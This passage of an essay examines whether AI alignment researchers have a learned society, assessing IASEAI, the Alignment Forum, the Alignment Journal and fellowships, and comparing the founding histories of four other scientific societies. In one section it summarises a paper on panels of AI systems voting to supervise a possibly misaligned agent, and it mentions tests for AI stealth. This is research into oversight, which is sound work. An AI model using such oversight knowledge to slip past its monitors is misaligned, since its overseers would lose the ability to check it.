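| $135 (AAAI's regular rate) | $270,000 | 7.2 |

To raise $1.95 million in one year, IASEAI would have to charge each member $975, or find 19,500 members at $100. Conference fees might raise more, since AAAI gets most of its income from its own activities. But if 800 people attended, each would have to pay about $2,440 to match the grant, before the cost of holding the conference. IASEAI could also run on less than $2 million a year as a modest society with volunteer officers, although it could not do as much policy work or let people attend for free.

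The Future of Life Institute provides most of IASEAI's funding, but both of its grants are for general support, so IASEAI can decide how to spend them. This leaves it much freer than a grant for a particular campaign would. Still, the association has to think about renewal. Its leaders would know that taking a position the institute strongly disliked might put a large part of their budget at risk, and this could affect their decisions even if the institute never gave them instructions.

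The institute takes its own policy positions. In 2024 it spent $5.3 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy. It backed a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed, and campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It raised only about $85,000 that year and paid for nearly everything from its endowment. Part of the endowment came from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. IASEAI's finances therefore depend partly on how long the endowment lasts and how the institute's board chooses to use it.

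### Whether it is a learned society

IASEAI meets half of the membership requirement. Individuals can join, and 2,000 members is a good number for such a young association. It is less clear that IASEAI admits people based on their work. The director of a humanitarian network can sit on the Council, which makes sense for an association that wants to hear from people affected by AI, but it also means that senior positions don't require research in the field.

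The association falls short on elections, at least for now. Its appointed first Council is not much of an objection, because a new society has no members to elect one, but it would be a problem if the second and third Councils were appointed too. Electing the Council might not be enough, because its job is to develop policies and offer guidance. If the board keeps the final say over money and staff, members would also need some control over the board.

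Certification is IASEAI's strongest point. Since 2026 it has had anonymous review, author replies and a published volume, and it rejects more than two-thirds of submissions. One volume is a short record, and reviewers will find it hard to apply a single standard across control theory, European law and psychiatric care, though all reviewed conferences on broad subjects have a similar difficulty.

IASEAI only partly meets the requirement that a society exist for a subject and not for a policy. Promoting research and building a community are ordinary aims for a learned society. Shaping policy can be too, if it means giving governments expert advice. Pressing for enforceable rules goes further, because a competent researcher might think such rules premature or harmful and would then belong to an association working against that view.

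The mission statement also leans towards one side of a technical argument by calling for AI systems that are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Russell has said that no current work offers a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that today's approach of training huge, opaque models on vast amounts of data may be unable to provide one. Many alignment researchers work on exactly those models and hope for good evidence of safety rather than proof. The 2026 reviewers do not seem to have penalized this approach. They accepted a paper on provably optimal learning under safety constraints, but they also accepted the tests for stealth, which can reveal a danger but not rule it out.

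One outside party supplies most of IASEAI's known funding, and there is no obvious replacement for it. It is unclear whether this amounts to control, so the fairest score is between 0 and 0.5.

IASEAI therefore has between two and two and a half of the five features, but a learned society should have at least four. A more generous assessor could give it full marks for membership and half for independence, but the total would still be only three.

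IASEAI's defenders could reasonably object that this test is hard on young organisations. Elections and independent income take years to establish, and IASEAI has made progress. Its most prominent product was a list of demands in its first year and a volume of more than 700 pages of reviewed research in its second. It brings together people who seldom publish in the same place, and it has persuaded AAAI to publish their work. Older societies also take positions on public questions and are still called learned societies.

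The argument against mainly concerns who controls the association. If IASEAI's leaders called for a ban on superintelligence and half the members thought this a mistake, those members could complain or resign, but they could do little else unless they have voting rights that CDAC Network did not mention. AAAI's members could vote against their leaders at the next election in a similar dispute. The steering committee's stated purpose was to create a voice for civil society, which needs to speak quickly and clearly. A society that had to consult 2,000 researchers with conflicting opinions would find that harder.

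The case against calling IASEAI a learned society is stronger at present. It is an association with policy aims that also runs a scholarly conference, and the conference is developing faster than the association's self-government. If IASEAI elected the people who hold real power, it would have about three of the five features. To reach four, it would probably also need its own income. Elections would cost very little, but raising income would be harder because IASEAI would have to either charge for a conference that began as free or find several new funders in addition to the first.

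## What alignment researchers have in place of a society

Learned societies certify research, bring researchers together, help train newcomers, honour good work, set rules of conduct and speak for their field. In alignment, a website, a new journal and a handful of nonprofits and companies cover certification, meetings and training, with some help from AAAI and IASEAI. They do much less to honour good work or set rules of conduct, and none of them can claim to represent alignment researchers.

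### The Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post and discuss technical work. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, a test version appeared in July 2018 and the full version on 29 October, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. The team behind LessWrong, an older discussion site with a strong interest in AI risk, built and runs the Alignment Forum. Its early backers included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which later gave money to IASEAI.

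The founders wanted to coordinate many researchers who worked at many organisations and took significantly different approaches. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but a forum offered "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". *Welcome & FAQ!*, which the site published in 2021, explains that posts appear immediately, many readers can rate them, and anyone can link to them. The founders hoped that researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field would develop good standards by arguing in one place.

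They also had evidence that researchers wanted informal discussion, which journals seldom print. In a survey during the test period, 34 early users rated how often they wanted to see each type of post, on a scale from one to five. New theoretical research scored 4.4. Informal discussion of methods and background assumptions scored 4.1, which meant roughly one post every week or two. Kuhn would expect this in a field whose members still argue about fundamentals, and a journal would have been a slow place for those arguments.

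The founders were right about speed. Within three years of the Forum's launch, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts a day. It is less clear that the reviewing was comprehensive. Posts averaged four or five comments each, and a comment can be a single line. *An Alignment Journal*, a plan for a new journal by Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, argues that online forums often fail to provide deep expert review for anything but the most popular work.

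*The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a proposal on the Forum, preceded *An Alignment Journal*. One reader, citing experience of publishing in journals, replied that it was far-fetched to expect deeper or better review from a journal than from the Forum. Which is better may depend on the paper. A post that interests ten experts may get better criticism on the Forum than two referees would give it. A long proof that nobody finds exciting may get no criticism there, whereas a journal editor would have to find someone to read it.

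Anyone can read the Forum, but few people can post to it directly. It had 50 to 100 members in 2021, about the same as at its launch. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member. The administrators usually offer membership only after several existing members are excited to see someone's work, and the best way to get noticed is to write good posts on LessWrong. Members can post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts to a queue. They get a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if the post is rejected.

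The Forum therefore selects members for their work, much more strictly than AAAI does. But members can only post and have no say in who runs the site. An independent board, which includes representatives of the main alignment organisations, oversees major decisions, and there is nothing in the FAQ about members electing it.

Publication on the Forum does not certify a result either. Members' posts go up without review. For everyone else, the administrators decide whether a post is a good fit, partly by checking whether members are already discussing it on LessWrong. Their rule of thumb is that anything worth raising with a colleague in the lab is welcome. That is sensible for a discussion site, but a post can meet this standard and still be wrong. A high score shows that readers valued a post. Some of them may have checked the argument carefully, but a university hiring committee has no easy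 way to tell whether they did.

### Meetings and training

Alignment researchers also meet in person, often at events that a single nonprofit organises. ILIAD, for example, is a conference series on the mathematical side of alignment. Its organiser is a project of Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs the PIBBSS research fellowship.

ILIAD's 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, had reviewed proceedings and experimented with paying reviewers. The organisers offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 for an excellent one, and $100 to the reviewer who wrote a public summary of the paper. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at $300 each, plus the summary, this came to about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference. Perhaps the scheme should have paid for the whole exchange, though the conference deadline may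 explain why the first reports were quick.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, runs a series of alignment workshops, including one in San Diego in 2025. Work can circulate through such meetings without a journal or learned society. For example, *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a talk that began as an essay on how human-like a safe AI system's motivations need to be. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gave a short version at the San Diego workshop and a longer one at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, then posted the recording and transcript online. Many colleagues could hear and question the argument within weeks.

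Alignment researchers would be easy to identify by the methods Kuhn suggested for small communities such as the phage group. But the people who attend workshops such as FAR.AI's don't control them. If FAR.AI decided to spend its money on something else, regular participants could organise their own workshop or ask FAR.AI to reconsider, but they could not vote to keep the old one.

Training is equally scattered. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) lists making it easier for new people to start technical research as one of the Forum's core goals, and the site launched with introductory series of posts. Such material needs steady upkeep. One newcomer commented on the 2021 FAQ that they had taken its reading list literally, started with the first item and found it a confusing introduction. Another reader pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, and a maintainer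 agreed that it needed updating.

Fellowships offer more direct help. MATS pairs people who are new to the field with experienced researchers. According to PulseAugur's *AI alignment*, its autumn 2026 programme runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 5 December, and covers alignment, security and governance. OpenAI also has a fellowship, in partnership with Constellation. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *OpenAI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) says it runs about twice as long, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with optional desks in Berkeley.

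Ten weeks is enough for a first project, but a doctorate takes years and usually covers more. A company that trains newcomers can also influence which problems they see as important. That is a reason to want other routes into the field, which MATS, PIBBSS and the universities provide. It need not deter people from OpenAI's programme, where fellows may learn things about advanced models that they could not learn elsewhere.

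### The Alignment Journal

The founders of the Alignment Journal want to supply the formal review that the Forum lacks. They chose a journal over a conference because a journal can publish all year and draw more easily on reviewers from neighbouring fields, and because conferences take a lot of work to organise. At first they invited selected authors to submit. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open to everyone. At the time, the journal's home page showed four papers under review and none published. Together, the four papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed.

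One of the four is about using AI systems to supervise other AI systems. A person can't approve every action of an AI agent that works for days, so a panel of other systems might vote on its proposals. The panel may be misaligned too, and the paper gives an exact condition under which the vote still protects the person. In the simplest case, where every reviewer has to approve, the vote is safe if the person's gain from any proposal, compared with a fallback plan, is at least a weighted sum of the reviewers' gains, with no negative weights.

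Suppose the person cares equally about cost and safety, while one reviewer cares only about cost and the other only about safety. Neither reviewer shares the person's goals, but if both gain from a proposal, the person must gain too, because the person's gain is the average of theirs. If a more lenient panel lets a proposal through despite *k* objections, the condition must hold for the remaining reviewers after any *k* are removed.

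#### What it will publish

This paper suits the Journal because its result doesn't depend on any particular AI model. The Journal's stated aim is to clarify and address the challenges of designing a superintelligent AI aligned with human values, and its editors want claims that would still matter without the specific model, dataset or benchmark used to test them. Theorems, impossibility results and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong" all qualify. The editors also ask whether a paper is correct, adds insight, and would be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

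They will normally reject without review any paper that presents a benchmark or tests what models can do or tend to do, unless it also makes a theoretical or conceptual advance. For now, they are unlikely to consider work on ethics or governance. This is relevant to whether one association could serve both fields.

The Journal would therefore turn away much alignment research. It invites rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems, but the tests for stealth that IASEAI accepted in 2026 might need more theory to be published there. AAAI's alignment track, which seeks useful measurements and tools, suits such work better. A narrow scope is reasonable for a new journal, since its editors can only judge subjects they know well, and the editorial board can widen it later.

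#### Paid reviewers and public summaries

The Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for being early. Riedel and colleagues expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 a review and gave a sample scale:

- $100, plus $20 for each page of the paper
- double that amount if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the public summary

On this scale, a reviewer would earn $600 for delivering an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early, and $1,500 for delivering an excellent one two weeks early and also writing the summary.

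The founders thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable for reviewing. They estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add 1.5% to 6%. Reviewing 100 papers a year would cost $300,000, which would have to come from another source because the founders planned to charge neither authors nor readers. They also recognised that payment could lead to quarrels over whose review was excellent, or tempt editors to favour their friends. Some government researchers can't accept the money, but they could ask the Journal to give it to a charity.

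The summary appears alongside the authors' abstract. In it, a reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. The authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they strongly object to something and can't persuade the reviewer or editor to change it. This gives reviewers some reason to be gentle, but readers should still learn much more from a summary than from the fact that a journal accepted the paper.

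The reader who doubted that a journal would improve reviewing also worried that a specialist journal could cut alignment off from mainstream AI and do little for its authors' academic careers. The choice of editors partly addresses the first worry, since they include Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist, and Benjamin Van Roy, an engineering professor at Stanford. The career problem will probably remain until the Journal has a reputation, which may take years.

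#### Who controls it

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, usually delegating each paper to another editor who leads the review. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, also co-chairs AAAI's alignment track. Seven advisers help with strategy but don't normally handle papers. They include Paul Christiano, who originated the method of training language models from human feedback, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run the operation.

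The Journal is not yet a separate legal body and operates as a project of its fiscal sponsor, Principles of Intelligence. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional support, and NTT Research contributed in kind. The Journal expects to become an independent nonprofit eventually.

Independence would not make the Journal a learned society, because it has an editorial board but no members. The senior editors approve and remove one another, and contributors, reviewers and readers have no vote. The founders say they want an institution that "belongs to the field" and will continue only if the community's feedback is positive. This leaves open who counts as the community and what its members could do if the editors ignored them. The Journal plans to adopt a formal system of governance,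 which could answer both questions.

Electing editors directly might make things worse, since authors whose papers were rejected would have a reason to vote out the strictest editors. A society can avoid this by having its members elect a council, which then appoints the editors. Members who think the journal has gone wrong can replace the council without voting on individual papers or reviewers.

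### Honours, misconduct and representation

The Journal plans to give awards, such as one for the paper of the year, and the Forum lists its highest-rated posts. For now, some of the most impressive honours held by the Journal's editors and advisers come from other fields. Jacob Tsimerman, an adviser who works on AI safety at OpenAI, won a Fields Medal in 2026 for research in arithmetic geometry. Van Roy is a fellow of IEEE, the engineering society, and of INFORMS, the operations research society. These honours are good evidence of ability, but an outsider can't use them to identify the most important work on alignment.

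No body appears to handle misconduct for alignment researchers as a group. Universities and companies can investigate their own staff. One of the Journal's advisers may act as an ombudsman, but only for complaints against its editors. AAAI has its code of ethics, but many alignment researchers may not be members. Suppose an independent researcher invented experimental results and posted them on the Forum. The administrators could remove the post, and other researchers could publish their suspicions. But nobody would have a duty to investigate, and the researcher could still apply for a fellowship whose organisers had never heard about it.

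Nobody has a mandate to speak for alignment researchers either. The Forum's board oversees a website, and the Journal's editors judge papers. IASEAI speaks to governments, but on behalf of a wider membership that does not seem to have elected its leaders. Researchers usually speak for themselves. Carlsmith's talk at Constellation, for example, came with a reminder that it did not represent Anthropic's views. A government that wanted the opinion of alignment researchers as a group would have to survey them or choose whom to ask.

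| Job | Who does it in alignment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying work | AAAI's alignment track, IASEAI's conference and the Alignment Journal | The Journal is new and narrow, and the Forum's review is informal |
| Gathering people | The Forum, ILIAD, FAR.AI, AAAI and IASEAI | Participants don't control the specialist meetings |
| Training entrants | Universities, MATS, PIBBSS and OpenAI's fellowship | No shared syllabus or qualification |
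| Honouring achievement | Other fields' societies, and the Journal if its awards go ahead | Few honours for alignment work itself |
| Setting conduct rules | Employers, AAAI and individual venues | No one investigates complaints across the field |
| Speaking for the field | Individuals, and IASEAI for a wider group | No one has a mandate from alignment researchers |

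## How four established fields founded their societies

The Alignment Journal has editors but no members. Risk analysts planned a similar journal in 1979, and they founded a society largely because they did not want a publisher to own the journal. Cryptologists, ecologists and conservation biologists started with meetings rather than a journal. All four groups founded a society within two years of starting to discuss one, and all four societies still exist.

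### Risk analysis: a journal in need of an owner

Risk analysts estimate how likely various harms are, how serious they would be and what might reduce them. Their subject was about ten years old when they organised. *History of the Society for Risk Analysis Through the Year 2000* (Deisler and Schwing, 2020) suggests that the first systematic study of risk as a problem for modern society was a 1969 paper by Chauncey Starr. During the 1970s, new environmental laws and federal agencies in the United States created demand for people who could judge how dangerous a chemical or a nuclear plant was. By 1979, two researchers at General Motors could gather about 100 known risk analysts for a symposium.

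These people worked on the same problem but shared few methods. Toxicologists gave animals large doses of a chemical and tried to work out how small doses would affect people. Engineers combined data with expert opinion to calculate the chance of an accident at a nuclear plant. Social scientists studied why people's fears often don't match the risks they face. Journals on cancer or genetic mutation preferred papers strictly on those subjects, so research that crossed fields often ended up in reports that few libraries held.

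Robert Cumming, who worked in the biology division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, thought a new journal would solve this. In February 1979 he spent several days in Stockholm with the geneticist Lars Ehrenberg, discussing what it should cover. Each then asked 40 or 50 colleagues on his own side of the Atlantic about the idea. Nearly all of them liked it, and a laboratory director in California told Cumming it was time to act.

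Eleven people met at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington on 1 October 1979. They assumed there would be a journal and spent much of the meeting discussing whether the publisher, a new nonprofit or a scientific society should own it. Some feared that researchers would lose control to a publisher, and most of the group preferred a society. They began drafting the society's constitution by marking up a copy of the Society of Toxicology's.

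*Interdisciplinary Vision* (Thompson, Deisler and Schwing, 2005) reports that the Society for Risk Analysis incorporated on 28 August 1980 and that its journal followed in March 1981. A statement from the society (2025) also gives 1980 as the founding year, but an old society newsletter gives 1981, probably because the first elected officers took over that June.

Most of the planners worked for government agencies around Washington, but they gave members a vote almost at once. Four officers, the immediate past president and nine councillors govern the society, and members elect three councillors each year for three-year terms. The planners agreed that the interim vice-president would not automatically become president, so that the first voters could choose a full set of leaders. The voters kept Cumming as president. For a year he also edited the journal and produced the newsletter, so the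 society depended heavily on him.

The society cost little to run. By June 1981 it had 443 members, who paid $30 a year, or $10 if they were students, so dues would have brought in at most about $13,300 a year. It had a little over $4,000 in hand, and a foundation and two federal agencies helped pay for the workshop that accompanied its first annual meeting. Some members asked there whether companies should be able to join. One objection was that, without safeguards, the society might become an "industrial tool".

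The longest-running argument has been about what risk analysis includes. The planners could not decide whether their journal should cover the psychology of risk, and at the first annual meeting people complained that there were too few behavioural scientists. The journal later opened to every aspect of risk. The society also let members with narrower interests form specialty groups. The largest, on decision analysis, has about 430 members according to the Society for Risk Analysis, almost as many as the whole society had in 1981.

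None of this settled whether risk analysis is a discipline. Deisler and Schwing, looking back after twenty years, still listed the question among the society's ongoing issues. *Risk Analysis and Society* cites a history of the field that draws partly on Cumming's 1981 writing and denies that risk assessment is a distinct branch of science. If that is right, the society has lasted more than four decades without being based on a discipline. Like the Parapsychological Association, it is a reason not to infer too much from a society's existence.

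### Cryptology: too many conferences

Cryptologists design ways to communicate and compute securely when an adversary may be listening or interfering. Governments had long kept most such work secret. Open academic research in the field was about six years old in 1982, counting from the 1976 paper in which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key.

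The US National Security Agency disliked this openness, and in the late 1970s and early 1980s it sought some control over what academics published. Reports from the time in *Accounts of IACR Formation* attribute the founding of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) to the need to coordinate conferences, rather than to self-defence against the agency. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, wrote that there had been so many conferences in so short a time that several people wanted somebody to coordinate them.

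David Chaum organised Crypto '82, a conference in Santa Barbara, California, and proposed an international association in his opening remarks. Attendees nominated a committee of seven, which met on the last day and chose a working title. Four of the seven worked for companies. The others were Chaum, who was at the University of California; Kahn; and a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories. The committee wanted to coordinate the dates, places and programmes of meetings, run some meetings itself and publish a bulletin.

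None of these accounts mentions government pressure. The founders may have had it in mind and kept it out of print, and a body that runs its own conferences is harder to silence than scattered individuals. But the crowded calendar is enough to explain the timing, so the pressure is better treated as background than as the cause.

The new association helped sponsor a European conference in Udine, Italy, in March 1983, months after the first committee meeting. Its *Journal of Cryptology* did not get its first editor until 1988, according to IACR's own list of officers.

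The same list suggests that regular elections took time to establish. Dorothy Denning became the first president in 1983, alongside seven founding directors. The remaining founders did not begin to rotate off the board until 1990, and Diffie and Chaum stayed until 1992. Diffie returned the next year for a three-year term, the usual length for elected directors since then. So a society can become self-governing even if its founders keep their seats for most of a decade.

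IACR's list of officeholders doesn't cover their disagreements, so it is little help in identifying the association's largest internal dispute. The best-known conflict of the field's early years was with the government. IACR presumably gets most of its money from conferences. For 2025, it lists its three general meetings, in Madrid, Santa Barbara and Melbourne, as well as specialist ones.

### Ecology: a vote against lobbying

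Ecologists waited much longer than cryptologists or risk analysts to form a society. *Advocating for the field* (Nyssa, 2015) dates ecology's emergence as a separate part of biology to the middle or late nineteenth century, so the field was roughly fifty years old when its American practitioners organised. In March 1914, Robert Wolcott wrote to Victor Shelford, an animal ecologist at the University of Illinois, to ask what he thought of a society for both botanists and zoologists. Wolcott wanted it to be for field work "rather than a society for the reading of papers".

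Henry Chandler Cowles then organised a meeting of plant and animal ecologists in a Philadelphia hotel lobby to discuss forming a society. On 28 December 1915, about 50 people at an AAAS meeting in Columbus, Ohio, voted to form the Ecological Society of America and adopted a constitution, according to the society's *1914*. Shelford became the first president. Some accounts date the society to 1914, when the talks began, but 1915 is the better date because nobody could join before then.

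*A Centennial History of the Ecological Society of America* reports that the society had about 100 founding members. By 1917 it accepted people whose research was still unpublished, and even people who were just interested in applying ecological principles. It launched a bulletin that year and a journal, *Ecology*, in 1920.

Members of the Ecological Society of America elected the editors of its journal, *Ecology*, in the same way as the other officers (Miyanishi 2014, *ESA's Third Decade*). The journal survived, so the risk of rejected authors voting out strict editors can't always be fatal, though in a small society the authors would have known the editors personally.

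Money was a bigger worry. Ordinary dues were $4 in 1928, and a second journal, *Ecological Monographs*, ran at a loss. The society invited members to pay $10 instead, with the extra $6 going to the journal. Forty-three members were doing so by 1942, which brought the journal $258 a year.

#### The preservation committee

In 1917 the society set up a committee on preserving natural areas, chaired by Shelford. Ecologists needed undisturbed land to study, and *Preservation for Science* (2012) connects the committee's politics to that need. At first the committee's members mainly listed places that deserved protection. But by 1936 Shelford was leading a campaign against a bill to allow mining in Glacier Bay National Monument in Alaska. He met the Park Service in Washington and sent hundreds of letters asking organisations to protest to Congress.

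Members of the Ecological Society of America had been uneasy about advocacy since at least 1928, according to Tiki-Toki's *Ecological Society of America through the years*. *The American Society for Mammalogy, the Ecological Society of America* describes a similar dispute among mammalogists over how far a scientific society should go to protect predators and other wildlife.

Shelford complained that his own society had covered less than 30% of the $3,996 that its preservation committee and a related committee had spent over 18 years. The society's share averaged less than $67 a year. In 1944 he asked that the preservation committee have more autonomy and the right to raise its own money.

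The society's executive wanted the committee to stop lobbying. The executive argued that the society was a research organisation and a scientific adviser, and that other groups in a new conservation council were better suited to influencing legislation. In 1945 it proposed a bylaw letting the committee give information and advice to people who wanted new laws, but not campaign for those laws itself. Members approved the bylaw 213 to 115.

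The society had about 700 members at the time, so nearly half voted and about 30% of all members supported the change. A year or two earlier, Shelford had circulated a questionnaire in which a large majority favoured active preservation work. Some members may have changed their minds, but supporters were probably more likely to return an unofficial questionnaire from the campaign's leader, so the ballot is better evidence of what members wanted.

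#### The Ecologists' Union

The chairmen of the society's two preservation committees, one for the United States and one for Canada, resigned. In March 1946 Shelford and others formed the Ecologists' Union to continue the work. Dexter (1978), who was the Union's secretary-treasurer for three years, recounts this in *History of the Ecologists' Union*. The parting was fairly friendly. The society promised to cooperate fully, and in 1950 the two groups held a joint session on research in natural areas.

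In September 1950 the Union reorganised and changed its name to the Nature Conservancy. The University of Illinois' *Victor E. Shelford pioneered the study of animal ecology* (2023) gives the date as 1951, when the renamed organisation incorporated. The Ecological Society remained an organisation of researchers and now has more than 10,000 members. The Conservancy, which the campaigners built, has more than a million and is much larger than a scientific committee could have become.

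The separation also suited ecologists who wanted both, since they could join the Union and the society, while those who disliked lobbying did not have to pay for it. It worked partly because preservation was a distinct activity that a separate organisation could take over. Separating the two would have been harder if members had thought preserving nature was part of the science itself.

### Conservation biology: advocacy inside the science

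In *What is Conservation Biology?* (1985), the biologist Michael Soulé called conservation biology a "crisis discipline". Its practitioners have to act before they know all the facts, so they need intuition as well as information. He compared its relation to ecology with that of surgery to physiology, since a surgeon with a bleeding patient can't wait for a complete theory of the body either.

Soulé's best example came from western New Guinea, where logging and resettlement were advancing fast when the Indonesian government asked biologists for advice on national parks. No biologist had visited two of the largest areas they recommended, but those areas seemed likely to contain species found nowhere else, and later expeditions confirmed that they did. The government fixed the park boundaries in 1981, and by 1985 development had already ruled out anything more than small adjustments. The biologists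 would probably have been too late if they had waited to be sure.

The example favours Soulé because the guess was right. A wrong guess could have used up money and political goodwill on land that mattered less. The example still shows that waiting is also a decision and has its own drawbacks.

Soulé gave the field two sets of basic assumptions. The first set contains testable claims about how nature works. For example, a population becomes much more likely to die out by chance once it falls below a threshold somewhere between 10 and 30 individuals. The second set is about values and begins with the claim that "diversity of organisms is good". Soulé accepted that nobody could test or prove this, but he included it because he thought ethical norms were part of any discipline organised around a crisis. The field's norms did not extend to the welfare of individual animals. A conservation biologist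 could regret that a fledgling starved and still regard its death as part of a natural process worth protecting.

#### Founding the society

*Society for Conservation Biology* traces conservation biology to a 1978 conference in San Diego that Soulé organised with Bruce Wilcox. At a second conference, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in May 1985, two committees led by Jared Diamond and Peter Brussard considered whether the field needed a society and a journal. The committees reported at the end of the conference. On 8 May the participants approved a society by acclamation and asked Soulé to take charge, according to the Society for Conservation Biology's *History of the Society*.

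The society incorporated in California in April 1986 and published the first issue of *Conservation Biology* in May 1987, with 25 papers from the Ann Arbor conference. More than 200 people came to its first annual meeting in June 1987. The society's chronology contradicts a former president's article for the Endangered Species Coalition, which dates the founding to 1988.

A board of governors runs the Society for Conservation Biology, and members vote on bylaw changes. The society owns its main journal and has started others, including one with the publisher Wiley (Society for Conservation Biology, 2026), so publishing is probably an important source of income. It has also employed policy staff since 2007, which the ecologists of 1945 would probably have voted against.

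#### The editor's dismissal

In 2012 the society dismissed the editor of *Conservation Biology* after she tried to get authors to remove advocacy statements from research papers. Forest Policy Pub's *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* (2015), which reprints part of an article by the journalist Keith Kloor, describes the charges of political interference that followed. A scientist Kloor interviewed thought the bias went deeper, and recalled a paper which found that certain warblers were not declining, contrary to what people assumed. He said reviewers attacked it viciously because they worried that it would weaken the case against tropical deforestation.

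That is one person's memory of a review some twenty years earlier, and the reviewers may also have had scientific objections. The editor's dismissal is stronger evidence, because she was trying to separate findings from recommendations. The board may have had several reasons for replacing her, but the dismissal was bound to discourage her successors from trying the same thing.

Most members may well have agreed with the board. The former president writing for the Endangered Species Coalition reports that "supermajorities" of them have consistently supported activism and advocacy. That support makes the policy democratic, but it doesn't resolve the warbler complaint, because a researcher with an unwelcome result needs fair reviewers most when the majority is against it.

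Much of conservation biologists' own writing on advocacy has been about reputation. *Credibility and advocacy in conservation science* (Horton, Peterson and colleagues, 2015) analysed 136 publications on the tension between science and advocacy. On average, 51.2% of the coded text expressed concern about scientists losing credibility, and 11.0% was about risks to biodiversity. Authors also wrote more about advising and reporting results (33.6%) than about advocating particular actions (20.8%). The study selected publications about this tension, so the figures can't show what conservation biologists worry about in general. They suggest that many who wrote about advocacy saw it as a professional risk.

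Medicine has a mission too, and few people think doctors are less scientific for wanting patients to live. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* asks why conservation biologists have more trouble being seen as scientific. One reason may be that patients usually want to recover, while a national park can cost loggers and farmers their income. Conservation biologists also disagree among themselves about the goal. In *What is Conservation Science?*, Kareiva and Marvier (2012) proposed replacing Soulé's principles with a set that gives more weight to people. Peter Kareiva was then chief scientist of the Nature Conservancy. Kloor's article in Issues in Science and Technology describes Kareiva's complaint that Soulé's approach had led ecologists to neglect the nature in suburbs, farms and ranches.

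### What the foundings have in common

| | Risk analysis | Cryptology | Ecology | Conservation biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society founded | 1980 | 1982 | 1915 | 1985 |
| Age of the field | About 10 years | About 6 years as an open subject | About 50 years | About 7 years |
| Early size | 443 members in 1981 | Enough people for several conferences | About 100 founding members | Over 200 people at the 1987 meeting |
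| Founders | Robert Cumming, with mostly government scientists | David Chaum and a committee, mostly from companies | Henry Cowles, Victor Shelford and others | Michael Soulé, Jared Diamond, Peter Brussard and others |
| What came first | Plan for a journal | Conference | Meeting | Conference |
| Journal | 1981 | 1988 | 1920 | 1987 |
| Government | Elected council from 1981 | Founding directors, then regular elections | Elected officers and editors | Board of governors; members vote on bylaws |
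| Money | Dues and sponsors | Probably conference fees | Dues and extra payments from some members | Probably dues and journals |
| Largest known dispute | What the subject includes | Open publication, with the government | Lobbying by a committee | Advocacy in research papers |

In each field, people were already meeting before a society gave their group a name and a constitution. Even the risk analysts had gathered at a conference in California in 1975 and at the General Motors symposium. Each group also relied on an older institution. The ecologists voted at an AAAS meeting, the risk analysts used the National Academy's rooms, and the other two groups founded their societies at conferences on university campuses.

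A few people did most of the work, and they needed little money. The risk analysts managed with $30 per person and some help from sponsors. None of the four groups seems to have needed a large donor to get started, though employers must have contributed a good deal of staff time.

The four fields also did not wait to agree on fundamentals before founding their societies. Kuhn's order, in which an accepted achievement comes first and the society later, fits cryptology best, since public-key cryptography gave researchers a striking result and many problems to work on six years before the association was founded. It fits conservation biology badly, because Soulé published his list of the field's assumptions in December 1985, seven months after the society began, and remarked that nobody had yet put them in order. Risk analysts founded their society while still arguing about whether psychology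 belonged in their subject.

The groups differed most over advocacy. The ecologists limited it, while the conservation biologists largely accepted it. Both societies have lasted, so a society can survive either choice, although the ecologists' choice gave their journal's editors less reason to favour one kind of result. The cryptologists and risk analysts had strong links to governments and companies and seem to have avoided a split over advocacy, though the risk analysts had a related worry about corporate members.

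### The societies that did not survive

All four societies survived, so they can't show how often such foundings fail. The features they share may be just as common among societies that folded, many of which probably also had an energetic founder and a successful first conference. The sample is also narrow, because all four began in the United States and three deal with threats to health or the environment.

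Failed societies are also hard to find, because they leave few records. Deisler and Schwing wrote the history of a successful one, the Society for Risk Analysis, only about twenty years after it began. They had help from its staff and access to its warehouse, but some of the early documents had never existed or were extraordinarily hard to find. A society that closed after three annual meetings would have no staff or warehouse, and nobody would ask its members to write its history.

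The Ecologists' Union, which ended after five years, is the nearest thing to a failure in these histories. Dexter blamed part of its difficulty on a class of supporters who paid no dues and were meant to give "moral support", but who became a burden and did nothing for its aims. Richard Pough, who joined its board in 1949, tried and failed to get money from the American Museum of Natural History.

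Dexter preferred to call the Union a transition between the old committees and the Nature Conservancy. It succeeded as a campaign but did not last as a society of professional ecologists. Shelford had wanted a group of ecologists who would work directly on preserving natural areas, but the Union grew into a conservation organisation that anyone could join.

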